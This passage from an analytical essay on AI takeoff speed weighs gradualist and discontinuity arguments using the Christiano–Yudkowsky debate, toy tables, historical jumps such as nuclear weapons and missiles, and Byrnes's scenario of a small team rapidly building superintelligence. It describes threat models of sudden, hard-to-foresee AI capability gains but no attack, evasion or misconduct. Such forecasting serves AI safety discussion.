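Step 1 can't be used to predict anything unless people agree beforehand on what counts as the field. In an online exchange after Christiano's debate with Yudkowsky, a commenter imagined a small group inventing a "Technology X" and using it to build powerful general AI. A gradualist could then claim the theory was right because AI was a crowded field but Technology X was not. Few people were working on aeroplanes in 1903, but the field looks busier if it includes balloons and airships. Yudkowsky had made a similar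 point about Go. Companies were investing billions in better software before 2016, but no other team of AlphaGo's size with access to Google's chips was trying to build anything like it.

One reply was that a narrow field will look jumpier because the ups and downs of many narrow fields cancel out in a broad one. The commenter accepted this but added that one narrow field can matter more than all the others. For example, the atomic bomb might look like a modest jump in an average over every military technology, even though it was the one that mattered.

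Christiano had a better reply, because it makes a prediction. New methods usually start out worse than the ones they replace. In a small field, nobody pays attention until the new method breaks the record, but in a large one, people notice it and invest heavily well before then. Suppose the old method scores 100 and gains 10 points a year, while a new one scores 20 and doubles every year.

| Year | Old method | New method |
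|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 20 |
| 1 | 110 | 40 |
| 2 | 120 | 80 |
| 3 | 130 | 160 |

In the last year the record rises from 120 to 160. That is four years of progress in one year, so the jump is three years, but anyone who had plotted both methods would have expected it. If the new method doubled every three months, it would reach 160 after nine months. The jump would then be a little over five years, and hardly anyone would have had time to notice the new method while it was still bad.

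So the boundary of the field matters less than how quickly a new method goes from performing poorly to outperforming the alternatives. Reasoning models are the clearest recent test, since they were a new method in a very crowded field. They brought a jump equal to about a year and a half of progress, then faster progress, and competitors had their own versions within months. That fits Christiano's prediction fairly well, though it is only one case. The commenter also made only the modest claim that progress over the next year is fairly predictable, and said a new technology within a decade would not be very surprising. Another gradualist in the exchange predicted only about three years of warning.

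### Do crowds make progress smooth?

The same commenter suspected that steady progress draws many people into a field, as it may have done in chess, rather than resulting from their numbers. When a field offers only a few large improvements, few people can contribute, and the field stays small. If the commenter is right, the size of the AI industry reflects the kind of progress AI is making now and is weak evidence of how it will progress over the next decade.

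A defender of gradual progress replied that AI progress would be more continuous in a world of a trillion people. The commenter agreed that progress would be faster but asked why it would be smoother. A simple model gives a reason. Suppose one research project in 10,000 makes a big discovery that adds 5,000 points to what a field can do, and every other project adds one point.

| Projects per year | Big discoveries | Each one equals this much ordinary progress |
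|---|---|---|
| 10 | one every 1,000 years | 500 years |
| 1,000 | one every 10 years | 5 years |
| 100,000 | ten a year | 18 days |

Big discoveries account for a third of all progress in every row, but in the largest field they don't stand out from the trend. More effort can therefore smooth progress even if discoveries remain as uneven as before.

The model works only because it limits how big a discovery can be. If one project in a billion were worth a trillion points, even the largest field would occasionally jump by ten million years of ordinary progress. We can't tell from the number of researchers whether discoveries that large remain to be made in general AI.

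A proper test would need fields that received money for reasons unrelated to their progress. Self-driving cars come fairly close, because much of the investment followed forecasts that turned out to be far too optimistic. Progress there was gradual, which is some evidence that people did not simply join fields where progress was already steady. But checking how well a car drives is also slow, and that could have kept progress gradual however many people worked on it.

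### Nuclear weapons and the speed of crossing an ocean

Weapons-makers had been trying to improve explosives for centuries before 1945. Grace measures an explosive's power by how much TNT would have the same effect as one unit of it. That figure rose from about 0.5 to 2 over roughly a thousand years, doubling about every 500 years. For the first nuclear weapons, it was about 4,500.

4,500 ÷ 2 = 2,250, or about 11.1 doublings

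11.1 × 500 ≈ 5,600 years of progress

This jump was far larger than the one in Go, and it did not happen in a neglected part of the economy. The Manhattan Project, which built the bombs, cost around $23 billion in 2018 dollars.

Christiano treated the atomic bomb as the outer limit of what was plausible. He pointed out that the United States accounted for about 35% of world munitions spending, and that the project took a couple of percent of the total. With the full cost included, the first bombs did not dramatically improve destruction per dollar, although a few more years and a few tens of billions of dollars would have made the improvement significant. Yudkowsky had already objected that dividing by an industry's total spending can make almost anything look like business as usual.

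Both points are fair, but the example still shows that heavy investment doesn't rule out a jump, since here the investment funded it. Grace lists several other likely causes: physicists had only recently discovered nuclear fission, fission releases far more energy than any chemical reaction, and by the time governments understood that a bomb was possible, it was already worth a huge effort. A defender of step 1 could say that bomb research was a tiny field until the war, but that brings back the problem of deciding where a field ends.

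Nuclear weapons also depend on a threshold. In a chain reaction, each splitting atom causes some average number of others to split. If that number is 0.999, a million splitting atoms dwindle to about 45 after 10,000 rounds, but if it is 1.001, they grow to about 22 billion. Yudkowsky uses these two numbers to illustrate how a tiny difference in ability might determine whether the process of AI improving AI dies out or explodes. As the disagreement between Patel and Erdil shows, it isn't known whether AI research has such a threshold or how close it is.

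The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic depended on a less abrupt threshold, the aeroplane's range. Grace calculates that if the Wright brothers' first aeroplane could have flown that far in 1903, it would have been only about six years ahead of progress in ship speeds. By the time aeroplanes had enough range to make the crossing, they had become much faster.

The same thing happened in 1957, when the Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental missile. It cut the time needed to send a weapon from Moscow to New York from about 14 hours to 24 minutes. Such a missile coasts for most of its flight, so it can travel that far only if it moves extremely fast, and the jump in range had to come with a jump in speed. Grace observes that someone who had been plotting rocket speeds could have predicted this.

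General AI may have a threshold like this at the point where a model can do a whole job without a person's help. If many occupations passed that point together, the effect on the world would be sudden even though the models were improving smoothly. But jobs differ greatly in how much reliability they need, whereas all aeroplanes had the same ocean to cross. Steadily improving models would probably cross thousands of separate thresholds over several years. The exception would be if a single missing ability, such as learning a new job from a few weeks of experience, were holding AI back in most occupations.

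Even then there might be some warning, as there was with rockets, if people measured the missing ability. They can't yet measure it well, because METR's time horizons become unreliable above 16 hours and a job lasts much longer than that.

### A new kind of AI from a small team

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) returns to the kind of scenario Yudkowsky used to describe, nicknamed "brain in a box in a basement". In it, a small team builds an AI that goes from unimpressive to far beyond human ability within days, weeks or perhaps months, using very little computing power.

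Steven Byrnes, a former physicist who works on AI safety at the Astera Institute, expects language models to level off before they become truly dangerous, according to Shapira in *The Man Who Might SOLVE AI Alignment*. He thinks the danger will come from the next kind of AI. Byrnes has spent years studying neuroscience, and he expects this AI to learn more like the brain does, through a method called actor-critic reinforcement learning. One part of the system chooses what to do, and another learns to predict how well things will turn out. The first part learns from those predictions. The two parts are a little like AlphaGo's policy and value networks, but Byrnes has in mind a system that could learn almost anything a person can.

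Byrnes estimates that getting from an early version to superintelligence would take only about 30 person-years of work. If the work could be divided neatly, 60 people could do it in six months. In that case, the new method would go from poor to best too quickly for others to notice and invest. Companies would also have plenty of spare computing power for it in the data centres they had built for language models.

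If Byrnes is right, step 2 is wrong about the property that Christiano relies on most, because only a tiny part of the enormous AI industry would matter. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay suggested how this could happen in a competitive market. Companies may be pursuing a shallow kind of intelligence that they can sell at every stage, while a deeper kind gets little investment because it is worth less until it is nearly finished.

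Christiano finds the small-team scenario even less plausible than it was in 2008, because important results increasingly come from giant projects. He thinks the open question is whether a $10 trillion company could grow explosively to $300 trillion. But his point about giant projects is about AI as it is now, and Byrnes predicts that the current approach will plateau.

General-purpose models have kept improving since Byrnes wrote the essay. They have solved famous open problems in mathematics and scored higher on broad tests. They are still weaker at open-ended judgment, so they could level off before they can do everything people can. But the longer they improve, the higher the record a new method would have to beat, and the better they become at helping large companies find that method first.

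The figure of 30 person-years is not absurd. AlphaGo's team of 15 to 20 people would have put in about that much work in two years, but they worked on one board game with exact rules. No one has built a brain-like system that comes close to general ability, so there is no trend to extrapolate. Byrnes's best evidence is the human brain, which shows that at least one other design works. That evidence does not depend on Go or protein structure, so showing that those two cases were special does not weaken it.
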